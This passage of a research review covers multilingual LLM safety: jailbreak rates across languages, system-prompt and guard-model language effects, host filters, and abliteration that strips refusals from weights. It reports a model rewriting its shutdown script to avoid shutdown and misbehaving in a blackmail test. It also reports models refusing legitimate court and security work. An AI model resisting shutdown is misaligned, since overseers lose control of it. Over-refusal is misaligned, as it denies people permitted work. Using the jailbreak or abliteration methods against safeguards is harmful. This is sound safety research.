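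The national institutes found more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in other languages. Asked in Telugu whether a man was someone's biological parent, one model answered with an invented story about the man's film career that drifted into English. The institutes required replies to be relevant as well as safe, so such answers generally couldn't earn credit for safety.

Translation can cause errors too. One MultiJail request asks how to hot-wire a car, but the Bengali version asks how to warm one up. The models often answered, and the judge marked 57% of the replies unsafe. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across the whole set, so bad translations don't account for the general pattern, but they do distort the extremes. The hot-wiring request accounts for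 seven of the fifteen largest values of τ, which casts some doubt on the study's finding that theft is the subject where safety carries over worst.

### Are Chinese models safer in Chinese?

Chinese models might be expected to refuse harmful requests at least as well in Chinese as in English, because their developers have more Chinese text, more Chinese-speaking staff and legal duties about what their models write in Chinese. Early safety tests of DeepSeek couldn't show whether this was true because they were mostly in English, as *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) pointed out.

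In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) put 32 harmful questions in both languages to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, with and without jailbreaks. They sent each question 25 times, and people reviewed the replies. The table below compares their results for the strongest combination of jailbreaks with those of two studies already described. Each figure is the share of requests that got harmful help, except in the study by Wang and colleagues, where it is the share that the model didn't refuse.

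| Model | Developer's country | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain requests (Wang and colleagues)** | | | |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | China | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | United States | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | United States | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| **Both main parts translated (Zhou, Yao and colleagues)** | | | |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 3.2% | 11.1% |
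| GPT-5.4-mini | United States | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| **Combined jailbreaks (Huang and colleagues)** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 69.1% | 84.8% |
| Qwen-Max | China | 79.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 32.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | United States | 79.1% | 76.6% |

All four Chinese models did worse in Chinese than in English. The only contrary evidence is the Stanford result for DeepSeek, which failed most often in English. Its average failure rate was about 3%, so the differences between languages were probably small.

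The evidence is mixed for a weaker claim, that Chinese models lose less safety than Western ones when a request moves from English to Chinese. DeepSeek lost 3.7 points, compared with 7.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.6 for Mistral, but GPT-5.4-mini lost nothing. Under Huang and colleagues' jailbreaks, the two Chinese models lost more than the two American ones. DeepSeek seems to handle Chinese more safely than Spanish. It gave unsafe help with 3.7% of requests when only the harmful act was in Chinese and 10.0% when only the act was in Spanish, while Gemini's rates were almost the same for both languages. Having more Chinese than Spanish in DeepSeek's safety training could explain this, but the difference between the two models could also be chance.

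The evidence is limited because none of these English–Chinese comparisons includes a Kimi, GLM or MiniMax model, and Huang and colleagues used only 32 distinct questions, each repeated 25 times. Political questions follow a different pattern, with Pan and Xu finding that models refused them more often in Chinese. Differences between Chinese models are also larger than most of the differences between languages. On a set of tests called CNSafe, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time against Alibaba's QwQ-32B and 3.6% of the time against its Qwen-Max, according to *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

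Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training misses much of the indirect language that Chinese internet users have invented to get past censors. That can't easily explain their own result, because they used careful translations of plain English questions. Translated tests leave out this indirect language. Writers may disguise a sensitive word by spelling out its sound or by using characters that look or sound similar, and other readers still understand it.

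*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small Chinese models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests worded this way. Attack success rates ranged from 30.6% for Qwen3-8B to 47.4% for MiniCPM4-0.5B. The models did worst on adult content, with rates of 53% to 77%, and best on privacy, where none exceeded 14%.

Some of the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a "successful attack" can mean that the model endorsed a bad option without giving any instructions. The overall success rates also don't match the rates by subject. Hunyuan-0.5B averages about 32% across the six subjects, but its overall rate is 44%. This makes the ranking of the models less reliable than the general finding that disguised wording often gets past their guardrails.

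The test includes 250 harmless questions that sound risky. The researchers wrote them to suit Chinese usage because English examples often don't work in translation. Several models that appeared safe also refused many of these questions.

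## How the language of the system prompt changes refusal

Users choose the language of their requests, but a company that serves customers in Chinese or Igbo must choose the language of the text it supplies, such as the system prompt. Translating one part of that text may affect refusal differently from translating another.

| Text | Example | What a translation could change |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's instructions | "You are a bank's assistant and discuss only accounts" | How the model understands its job and its limits |
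| The safety warning in those instructions | "Check that a request is safe before opening a web page" | How much the warning adds to trained refusal |
| The guard model's policy | A list of what counts as a violation | Which answers or actions the guard blocks |
| The required answer language | "Reply in Igbo" | Whether the model writes something it would refuse to write in English |

Few studies vary one of these factors while holding the others constant. The best evidence comes from an experiment with web-fetching agents and from a Swiss court where refusals interfere with legitimate work.

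### Requests, web pages and answers

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. The page was a saved copy that contained direct help with the harmful task. A model could decline to fetch the page, or read it and then refuse to help.

The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, used 296 harmful requests, ten models and seven languages (English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole). In the main runs they changed the language of the request, the page, or the answer the model had to give, one at a time. The system prompt stayed in English and instructed the model to judge whether a request was appropriate and safe before using the tool.

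When only the request was translated, the models fetched the page for an average of 67.4% of requests, up from 46.9% in English, and the rate rose in all ten models. Both averages are high partly because 80 of the requests were about copyrighted text, and the models fetched the page for 88% of those even in English. Without those requests, the rates are about 32% in English and just over 56% in the other languages.

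| Models | Measure | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models (3 to 14 billion parameters) | Fetched the page | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| | Harmful answer after fetching | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) and Gemma 4 (31B) | Fetched the page | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| | Harmful answer after fetching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
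| Four closed models | Fetched the page | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |
| | Harmful answer after fetching | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

(The closed models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025.)

The small models gave fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages, largely because they didn't understand the requests. In a separate check, they could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in the four lower-resource languages. The closed models understood far more, fetched more pages and gave more harmful answers.

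The closed models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. A general tendency to use the tool more in less familiar languages doesn't explain this rise. When Nawal and colleagues sent harmless requests to summarise the same pages, the models fetched the page for about 95% of them in both languages. Supplying the address doesn't explain the rise either. When the request told the closed models to consult the web but gave no address, they used the tool for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and for 24% to 58% in the other languages.

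The figures for fetching are more reliable than the figures for harmful answers, because the software records every use of the tool, while GPT-4o graded the answers. Native speakers agreed with GPT-4o's grades 78% to 85% of the time in English, Chinese and Hindi, but none checked the grades in the other four languages.

Translating only the web page made no consistent difference, perhaps because the models still mostly answered in English. The required answer language mattered more, so a formatting instruction such as "reply in Hindi" can evidently weaken a safeguard. With an English request and a translated page, the closed models gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when they had to answer in English and 57.4% when they had to answer in the language of the page. Nearly all of that rise came from Chinese and Hindi, where the rate rose by 12.3 points. About half of the answers that became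 harmful had been refusals when the model had to answer in English.

### A translated system prompt

For the four closed models, Nawal and colleagues also translated the system prompt and the tool descriptions into the language of the request. The table shows how often the models then fetched the page for a harmful request.

| Language of the request | English system prompt and tool descriptions | Translated system prompt and tool descriptions | Difference (95% interval) |
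|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 41.7% | 47.5% | +5.8 points (2.1 to 9.6) |
| Hindi | 26.7% | 37.9% | +11.2 points (7.1 to 15.8) |
| Igbo | 52.7% | 64.9% | +12.1 points (7.6 to 16.4) |
| Swahili | 41.7% | 52.9% | +11.2 points (6.7 to 15.8) |

The researchers tested whether the earlier rise came from a clash between a foreign-language request and English instructions. If it had, translating the instructions should have brought the rate back down, but it went up in all four languages.

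The cause is hard to identify because the researchers translated the tool descriptions along with the system prompt, which contained the model's job description and the safety instruction. The safety instruction may have less effect in Igbo than in English, or the model may understand its tool better when everything is in one language and so use it more readily.

Safety warnings sometimes have little effect even in English. In another test, the four small open-weight models fetched the page for 67.7% of harmful requests. This fell to 62.1% with a standard safety warning in the system prompt, and to 55.8% with both the warning and a ban on harmful use in the tool description. One small Qwen model fetched the page more often with the warning (82.4%) than without it (67.2%). If warnings had equally little effect on the closed models, a poorly translated warning could hardly explain a rise of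 11 or 12 points, but closed models may well follow warnings more closely.

The test of translated instructions used four closed American models, so it provides no direct evidence about Qwen or DeepSeek. It also measured only whether the models fetched the page, not whether they gave harmful help. The models' starting rates were lower than in the main experiment (52.7% against 73.3% in Igbo), so the increases can't simply be added to the 67.4%.

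### Refusals at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add an unrequested warning. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

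The researchers searched more than 15,000 public rulings and selected 100 of the most severe passages, most of them about sexual offences or the abuse of minors. They prepared each passage in French, German, Italian and English, and asked five open-weight models to translate or summarise it. Varying the languages of the passage, the instruction and the output gave 5,200 prompts. They sent each prompt three times, and three language models judged the replies by majority vote.

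| Model | Developer's country | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to a summary | Added a warning to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20B) | United States | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | United States | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus (70B) | Switzerland | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | United States | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
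| Qwen3 (32B) | China | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3, the only Chinese model of the five, never refused or added a warning, which made it the least obstructive for this work. But Apertus and Gemma almost never refused either, so not all Western models tend to refuse legal texts. Every request in the test was legitimate, so Qwen3's lack of refusals could reflect good judgement or weak refusal training. Refusal rates would be lower in the court's daily work, because the researchers chose extreme passages.

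Wuhrmann and colleagues then tried different system prompts on Llama. One prompt was a single sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the court. A longer one described the work, and another added explicit permission to reproduce disturbing material. They wrote each of these in all four languages and sent 500 of the original requests once per system prompt.

The single sentence halved the refusal rate. Explicit permission mostly reduced warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals, which surprised the researchers. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the user's instruction, though the researchers say this needs a larger test.

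Llama had previously refused half of the 500 requests or answered them with a warning. Refusal is partly random, so Llama would have answered some of these without a warning on another try, whatever the system prompt. Depending on how the researchers measured the baseline, this could exaggerate the benefit of having a system prompt. It shouldn't affect the comparison between matching and non-matching languages.

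The language of the user's instruction had the opposite effect. Refusals rose when the instruction was in the language of the passage instead of the language of the requested output. The odds of a refusal were then about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for gpt-oss. For a model that otherwise refuses 5% of requests, those ratios would mean refusal rates of about 8% and 12%. Using one language throughout therefore does not always reduce refusals.

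### Willingness to refuse and ability to tell requests apart

Both studies found fewer refusals when the system prompt was in the user's language. In the retrieval experiment, fewer refusals meant more pages fetched for harmful tasks, while at the court they meant less interference with lawful work. Whether a drop in refusals is good or bad therefore depends on which requests the model has stopped refusing.

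*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates the two possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The theory then defines two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The quantity d′ measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and c measures its overall bias against refusing.

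In an invented example, a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. A new system prompt raises c by 0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged, so the model is as good at telling the two kinds of request apart as before, but it now refuses 78% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones. A court clerk would welcome this change, but a security team would not.

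In the paper, the type and clarity of the system prompt affected c (a model's overall tendency to refuse or answer) more, and more consistently, than d′ (its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones). If translating the system prompt works the same way, it makes a model more willing to answer in general.

Translating the request seems to have a worse effect, because it makes the models much less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the retrieval experiment, the closed models declined to fetch the page for 60.9% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones in English, compared with 26.7% and 4.7% in Igbo. If these averages are treated as if they came from a single model, d′, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of request, falls from about 2.0 to about 1.1. It is unknown whether a translated system prompt adds to this effect, because the test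 of translated instructions used only harmful requests and the court's test used only legitimate ones.

### One English safety instruction for 16 languages

A company can also use the same English safety instruction in every market. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, tested this in 16 languages. Fukui simulated groups of ten agents living in a residential facility, where social and sexual coercion increased over 15 turns. Some or all of the agents received an English preamble telling them to refuse to take part in coercion and protect vulnerable people. The agents talked to each other in the language being tested.

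Fukui measured the result with an index of "collective pathology", which rises when agents write more private thoughts and sexual words and falls when they use more protective words. As more agents received the preamble, the index fell sharply in English but rose in Japanese. Across the 16 languages, it fell in eight and rose or hardly changed in the other eight, including Chinese, Korean, Dutch and French.

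The index is weak evidence that an English preamble makes agents less safe in other languages, because it counts keywords and doesn't measure refusal. The difference between the two groups of languages came almost entirely from private thoughts, which aren't harmful in themselves. On the turn that introduced forced intimacy, Japanese-speaking agents with the preamble refused 74% of the time and English-speaking ones 37%, the opposite of what one would expect from the index.

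The preamble raised the index in Japanese only for Llama 3.3, and not when Fukui repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. In English, the index fell for all three models, though the fall for Qwen could have been due to chance.

Fukui didn't compare the English preamble with a translated one. (The preamble stayed in English according to two passages of the paper, but a third lists it among the translated materials.) A smaller experiment varied the language of an extra instruction that told agents to address each other as individuals. In Japanese-speaking groups, the index was 0.43 with the instruction in Japanese and 0.49 with it in English, so the language made little difference there.

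### Guard models and the language of their policies

A guard model's instructions are usually in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested what happens when the user writes in another language. They took 1,220 recorded agent steps, each labelled safe or unsafe, and translated only the user's original request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's actions stayed the same, so any change in a guard's verdict was due to either the language or chance. To measure how often verdicts changed by chance, they changed only the spacing of the English request.

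They tested 19 guards. The table gives six of the general-purpose models, all of which received the same English guard instructions.

| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, English request | Attacks caught, English request | Main change after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 97.7% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | 98.8% | None of significance |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.3% | 99.7% | About 1 point fewer harmless steps blocked |
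| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 35.0% | 100% | About 1 point fewer harmless steps blocked |
| Nemotron 3.5 (30B) | 33.8% | 97.7% | Up to 5.0 points more harmless steps blocked |
| Nemotron Nano (9B) | 17.2% | 54.0% | Up to 7.4 points fewer attacks caught |

The two Chinese models in the table were steady across languages, but they blocked about a third of harmless steps even before translation. Nemotron 3.5, from the American company Nvidia, blocked about as many. Size seems to matter more than the developer's country. After translation, guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, and only guards with fewer than 10 billion caught a significantly smaller share of attacks. None of the languages was Chinese, and GLM 5.2 and Claude weren't tested in Swahili or Amharic.

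Guards trained specifically to supervise agents changed their verdicts most. One of them, ShieldAgent, reversed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. The changes clustered on a few requests. Translating a request for a Paris hotel into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that another specialised guard blocked from 12% to 92%. The test used only 58 different requests, so a few like that can noticeably affect an average.

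Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable, apparently because it judged the agent's actions without using the user's request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted the request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. The language of the request can't affect a guard that works this way, but the guard may fail when an action is acceptable only because the user asked for it.

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* translated the policy itself. Its test used 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, in English and Farsi. Three models answered them, and three guards scored each answer twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi. A bilingual reader would have no reason to score the same answer differently, but the guards often did:

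- FlowJudge's two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 3 of 180 answers.
- Glider's differed by that much for 78 of 180.
- GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict on about 27 of 180.

FlowJudge gave nearly everything a high score, which leaves little room for disagreement, so its consistency may not be a strength. With the Farsi policy, Glider was usually stricter and further from a Farsi-speaking human's scores, and it also criticised answers for terms they didn't contain. Glider and FlowJudge scored everything only once, so some of Glider's disagreements may be random. The GPT-5-nano figure is an average of three runs.

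*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of ten languages, suggests that the effect of language depends on the guard. It scores guards by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 50.2 when the conversation and the policy were in English, 44.5 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 37.6 when both were. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, scored 58.3, 60.5 and 60.9 in the same three settings. However, both guards normally apply built-in rules, so the scores may reflect how well they handle the languages more than how well they follow a translated policy.

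### Thinking in English, translating and testing

One simple remedy is to tell the model to think in English, where its safety training is usually strongest, and then reply in the user's language. This may make its answers worse. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that cross-language instructions in system prompts were associated with lower accuracy and consistency, often because the meaning shifted when the model changed language. That study measured general performance, so it doesn't show whether such an instruction improves refusal.

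The evidence is better for making the model answer in English. In the retrieval experiment, the closed models' rate of harmful answers was 12.3 points lower when they had to answer in English than when they had to use Chinese or Hindi. A company could ask for an English answer and have separate software translate it for the customer. The benefit would be limited, since the closed models still gave harmful answers about half the time in English.

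Translating the request into English before the model reads it could do more. If it worked perfectly, the closed models would have fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful Igbo requests, their English rate, instead of 73.3%. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) lists an existing method, E-Proxy, that also uses a widely used language to judge safety in other languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating requests before a guard checks them, but didn't test it.

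Translating users' requests into English could make some models less safe. In the Stanford study, Grok gave more harmful answers in English than in Bengali or Javanese. Translators also make mistakes, as with MultiJail's hot-wiring request, and a mistranslation that makes a dangerous request look harmless would hide the danger from every later safeguard.

The translator may also refuse. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that most mainstream models wouldn't translate some of the court's passages, so they used Grok 4.3 because its safeguards were weak. GPT-4o was more willing to translate short requests. When Zhou and colleagues had it translate 300 harmful ones into Chinese, it refused only one. A translator's refusal could serve as a warning sign in a filter, but at the court it would recreate the original problem.

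None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without testing it in the language of deployment. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested defences in ten languages on six models. Asking a model to check its own answer and using small multilingual classifiers both helped detect unsafe replies, but their effectiveness varied by language and model.

A useful test would run the whole assistant as customers will use it, with the same system prompt, tool descriptions and guard policy. It would include both legitimate and harmful requests and send each several times. People who read the language well should check a sample of the replies. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes similar work in which native speakers scored answers to asylum questions in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto. The team then wrote its guard policies to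 address recurring failures.

Scoring needs as much care as translation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports attacks on three models with requests in lower-resource languages, scored in three ways. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained grader, and 2.7% with a third method. Many of the supposed successes were useless to an attacker. In 31 of 50 replies, one model merely translated the request back into English.

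### Chinese models under Chinese system prompts

A brief search of recent preprints turned up no test that ran Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM under both Chinese and English system prompts, although one may exist. The nearest evidence concerns the language of the request. Nawal and colleagues' main experiment included Qwen3.5 (27B) and Google's Gemma 4 (31B), which are similar in size and both have open weights. Their results fill half of the cells that a full comparison would need:

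| System prompt | Request | Qwen3.5 fetched the page | Gemma 4 fetched the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 32.1% | 34.1% |
| English | Chinese | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| Chinese | English | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chinese | Chinese | Not measured | Not measured |

Translating the request into Chinese raised the rate by about 12 percentage points for the Chinese model and 13 for the American one, so the Chinese model had no particular advantage in Chinese on this measure. After fetching the page, Qwen3.5 gave harmful answers 34.7% of the time in English and 54.2% in Chinese, while Gemma's rate stayed at about 77% in both languages.

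On some subjects, Chinese models can do far worse in Chinese than in English. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) examines how models respond to coercive control of women. DeepSeek "held the line" in 84% of its English replies but only 2% of its Chinese ones. Qwen did so in 96% of its English replies and 25% of its Chinese ones. These were the largest drops in the study.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared nine models that also process images, varying both the developer's country and the language of the prompt. All nine, Chinese and non-Chinese, followed the Chinese state's framing more often when the prompt was in Chinese, by 3 to 26 points. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese. The same design would work for harmful requests, with the language of the system prompt as a third variable.

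The missing cells matter because at least two explanations fit the retrieval results. English instructions may strengthen refusal because most safety training is in English. Alternatively, mixing languages may make a model more likely to refuse, and matching them would remove that effect. The table gives invented refusal rates for harmful requests under each explanation.

| System prompt | Request | If English instructions strengthen refusal | If mixing languages makes the model cautious |
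|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 70% | 70% |
| English | Chinese | 58% | 58% |
| Chinese | English | 64% | 76% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 52% | 52% |

The two explanations lead to different predictions only when the system prompt is in Chinese and the request is in English. Testers leave this combination out, perhaps because an assistant for English speakers would not normally have a Chinese system prompt.

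The test should run open-weight models from both groups on the same machines with no provider filters, to isolate the effect of the developer's country. For example, it could pair Qwen with Gemma, and GLM or DeepSeek with gpt-oss and Mistral. Each group needs several models, because models from the same country often differ from each other more than the two groups' averages do. Another version could keep the safety warning in English and the rest of the system prompt in Chinese, to separate the effects of the two texts that Nawal and colleagues translated together.

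Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart so that both d′ and c can be calculated. Discarding badly translated requests can change the mix of subjects. Zhou and colleagues began with 20 requests about chemical or biological harm and kept only the 3 that worked in every combination of languages.

The test would have to be fairly large. With 296 requests, the margin of error on a single rate near 45% is about six points either way, as big as the effect that translating the system prompt had in Chinese. If each cell used different requests, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 48% would require about 1,100 requests per cell. Using the same requests in every cell should reduce that number, and sending each one several times would reduce the effect of chance refusals.

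## What remains of the safeguards when the weights are downloaded

Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get any filters its host runs. Most published tests cover a model only with those filters or only without them, so they can't show how much of its safety comes from the filters.

### The same model with and without its host's filters

The best measurement so far is the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee that didn't depend on the results. The assessment tested the August 2026 version of V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes as filters on the provider's side.

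Jailbreaks that adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. An 18.2-point gain would make up for less than half of a 40-point loss.

Concordia AI also tested whether the model would try to avoid being shut down. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. No user had asked for this, so the guardrails apparently affected the model's own actions as well as its replies to harmful requests. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, so these percentages are poor predictions of what it would do in real use, and Concordia AI advises caution about them.

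Host filters differ in strength and can change. In May 2026, FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked 98% to 100% of the time on an earlier version of V4 Pro accessed through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek may have improved its filters since, or FAR.AI's attacks may have been better at avoiding them.

Two smaller comparisons show the same effect at other companies. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Moonshot's own service rejected some requests as high-risk, but that the model answered all of them through another provider. The requests were questions about company finances, so the filter was blocking legitimate work. CL Security Labs tested a 405-billion-parameter model on the American host Together AI. None of its attacks succeeded on the shared service, but 26.6% succeeded on a dedicated server. CL Security Labs attributes the difference to the host's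 filtering.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's filtered service with an unfiltered host. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Kimi K3 misbehaved in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and 22% to 26% on the unfiltered host. But the model's reasoning was also switched off on the unfiltered host, so the difference doesn't measure the filter's effect. Agarwal more plausibly blames the filter for the empty replies that Moonshot's service returned to most of a set of harmless prompts, of which the unfiltered model refused only 4%.

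### Unequal safeguards in published comparisons

Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one can be misleading if filters can change a result by tens of points. CAISI made this comparison in its July 2026 safeguard and hijacking tests, which ran the American models with their public filters on and the Chinese models as downloaded weights with no added filter.

The difference affects some published gaps more than others:

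| Comparison | Filters on Western closed models | Filters on Chinese models | Effect on the gap between the models' own refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: biology questions, exploit tasks and hijacking, 2026 | On | None | Probably overstates it |
| CAISI: DeepSeek and American models under jailbreak, 2025 | Probably on | Probably none | Probably overstates it |
| Nguyen and colleagues: agent hijacking | Possibly on | None | May overstate it, but the ranges overlapped anyway |
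| CAISI: GLM-5.2 against DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | Not included | None | No effect |

The size of the error is unknown, because CAISI didn't repeat its safeguard tests on the American models with the filters off. If those filters helped as much as DeepSeek's guardrails did, they could explain much of the biology gap. But a filter adds little when the model would have refused anyway, so the filters may have made less difference for the American models.

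CAISI's comparison is fair for a company choosing between Anthropic's public service and a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines, because those are the set-ups it would get. The comparison probably exaggerates any difference in how carefully Chinese and Western developers train their models. It also understates how easily a determined criminal could misuse GLM-5.2, since the criminal can alter the model to stop it refusing. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

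Agent tests can also be unequal because the models run in different agents. *CyberDualEval* (2026) ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in those companies' own coding agents, and three Chinese open-weight models in a general-purpose one. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for an exploit or a proof of concept (a program that demonstrates a flaw), including 157 proofs of concept that the benchmark rated as lower risk. This looks more like a blanket rule or a filter than a judgement about each request. The coding agents' own instructions may also have contributed.

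### Removing refusals from downloaded weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, wherever its developer is based. Abliteration does this by altering the weights directly, and further training can have a similar effect.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. They also required each altered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because tampering can otherwise produce a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% when they took one kind of tampering to its extreme.

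Even with the condition, the researchers could alter all 21 models, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, to score above 0.74 for harmful help. They also altered two larger models. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 (70B) scored 0.93.

Some of the 21 models had extra training meant to resist tampering. The researchers also applied seven such defences to three models, and none held up against the full set of attacks. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9% and still didn't prevent the harm. One defence did reduce Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, so a defence like that might stop a low-effort attempt.

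Newer models don't reliably resist removal either. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer models from four families, using several removal methods with the same limited search for each. An automated judge counted refusals of 972 harmful prompts. The table gives each model's refusal rate before removal and the lowest rate any method achieved.

| Family | Developer's country | Older model | Newer model |
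|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (32B and 27B) | China | 76.8% → 3.9% | 89.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma (27B and 31B) | United States | 88.3% → 26.6% | 89.3% → 0.6% |
| Olmo (both 32B) | United States | 83.2% → 3.6% | 84.1% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small | France | 55.7% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 4.0% |

The newer Gemma lost almost all its refusals, while the newer Qwen and Olmo kept somewhat more than their predecessors. Young ran each method only once on these models, and repeated runs on smaller models varied by about ten points, so differences of that size could be due to chance. After one failed attempt, the newer Gemma still refused 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the unaltered model did.

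The refusals that remained in Qwen and Olmo seem to be due more to Young's limited search than to any real resistance. Altered copies of the same two models that other people had already published refused only 1.4% of the prompts for Qwen and 0.7% for Olmo. These copies scored within a point of the originals on general ability.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it more capable. In an earlier study that Young cites, removing refusals raised a model's unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The harm an altered model can do therefore still depends on its original capabilities.

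None of these three studies altered a DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi model. The largest DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models are many times bigger than any model the studies tested, which makes them more expensive to run and alter. CAISI nevertheless treats open-weight models in general as vulnerable.

### Refusal removal at the Swiss court

Refusal removal also has legitimate uses. Wuhrmann and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 (70B) so that staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court could translate and summarise disturbing rulings. They then measured what else had changed:

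| Measure | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a court task | 6.8% | 0% |
| Added a warning to a court task | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge score | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Truthfulness score | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Gave help with harmful requests | 14.5% | 55.5% |

Translation quality fell by less than 2% of the grading scale. The altered model may have written more faithful summaries, because the original sometimes left out important details of an offence. But the judges didn't agree well on which summaries had softened the facts, so this benefit is uncertain.

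The researchers aimed their changes at the court's refusals, but the changes also removed much of the protection against unrelated harmful requests, and compliance with those requests rose nearly fourfold. A different altered copy of the same model, which anyone can download, complied with 82.5% of harmful requests. The researchers didn't release their altered weights, and the court can manage the risk by keeping the model on its own machines and limiting who uses it.

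### Origin and openness compared

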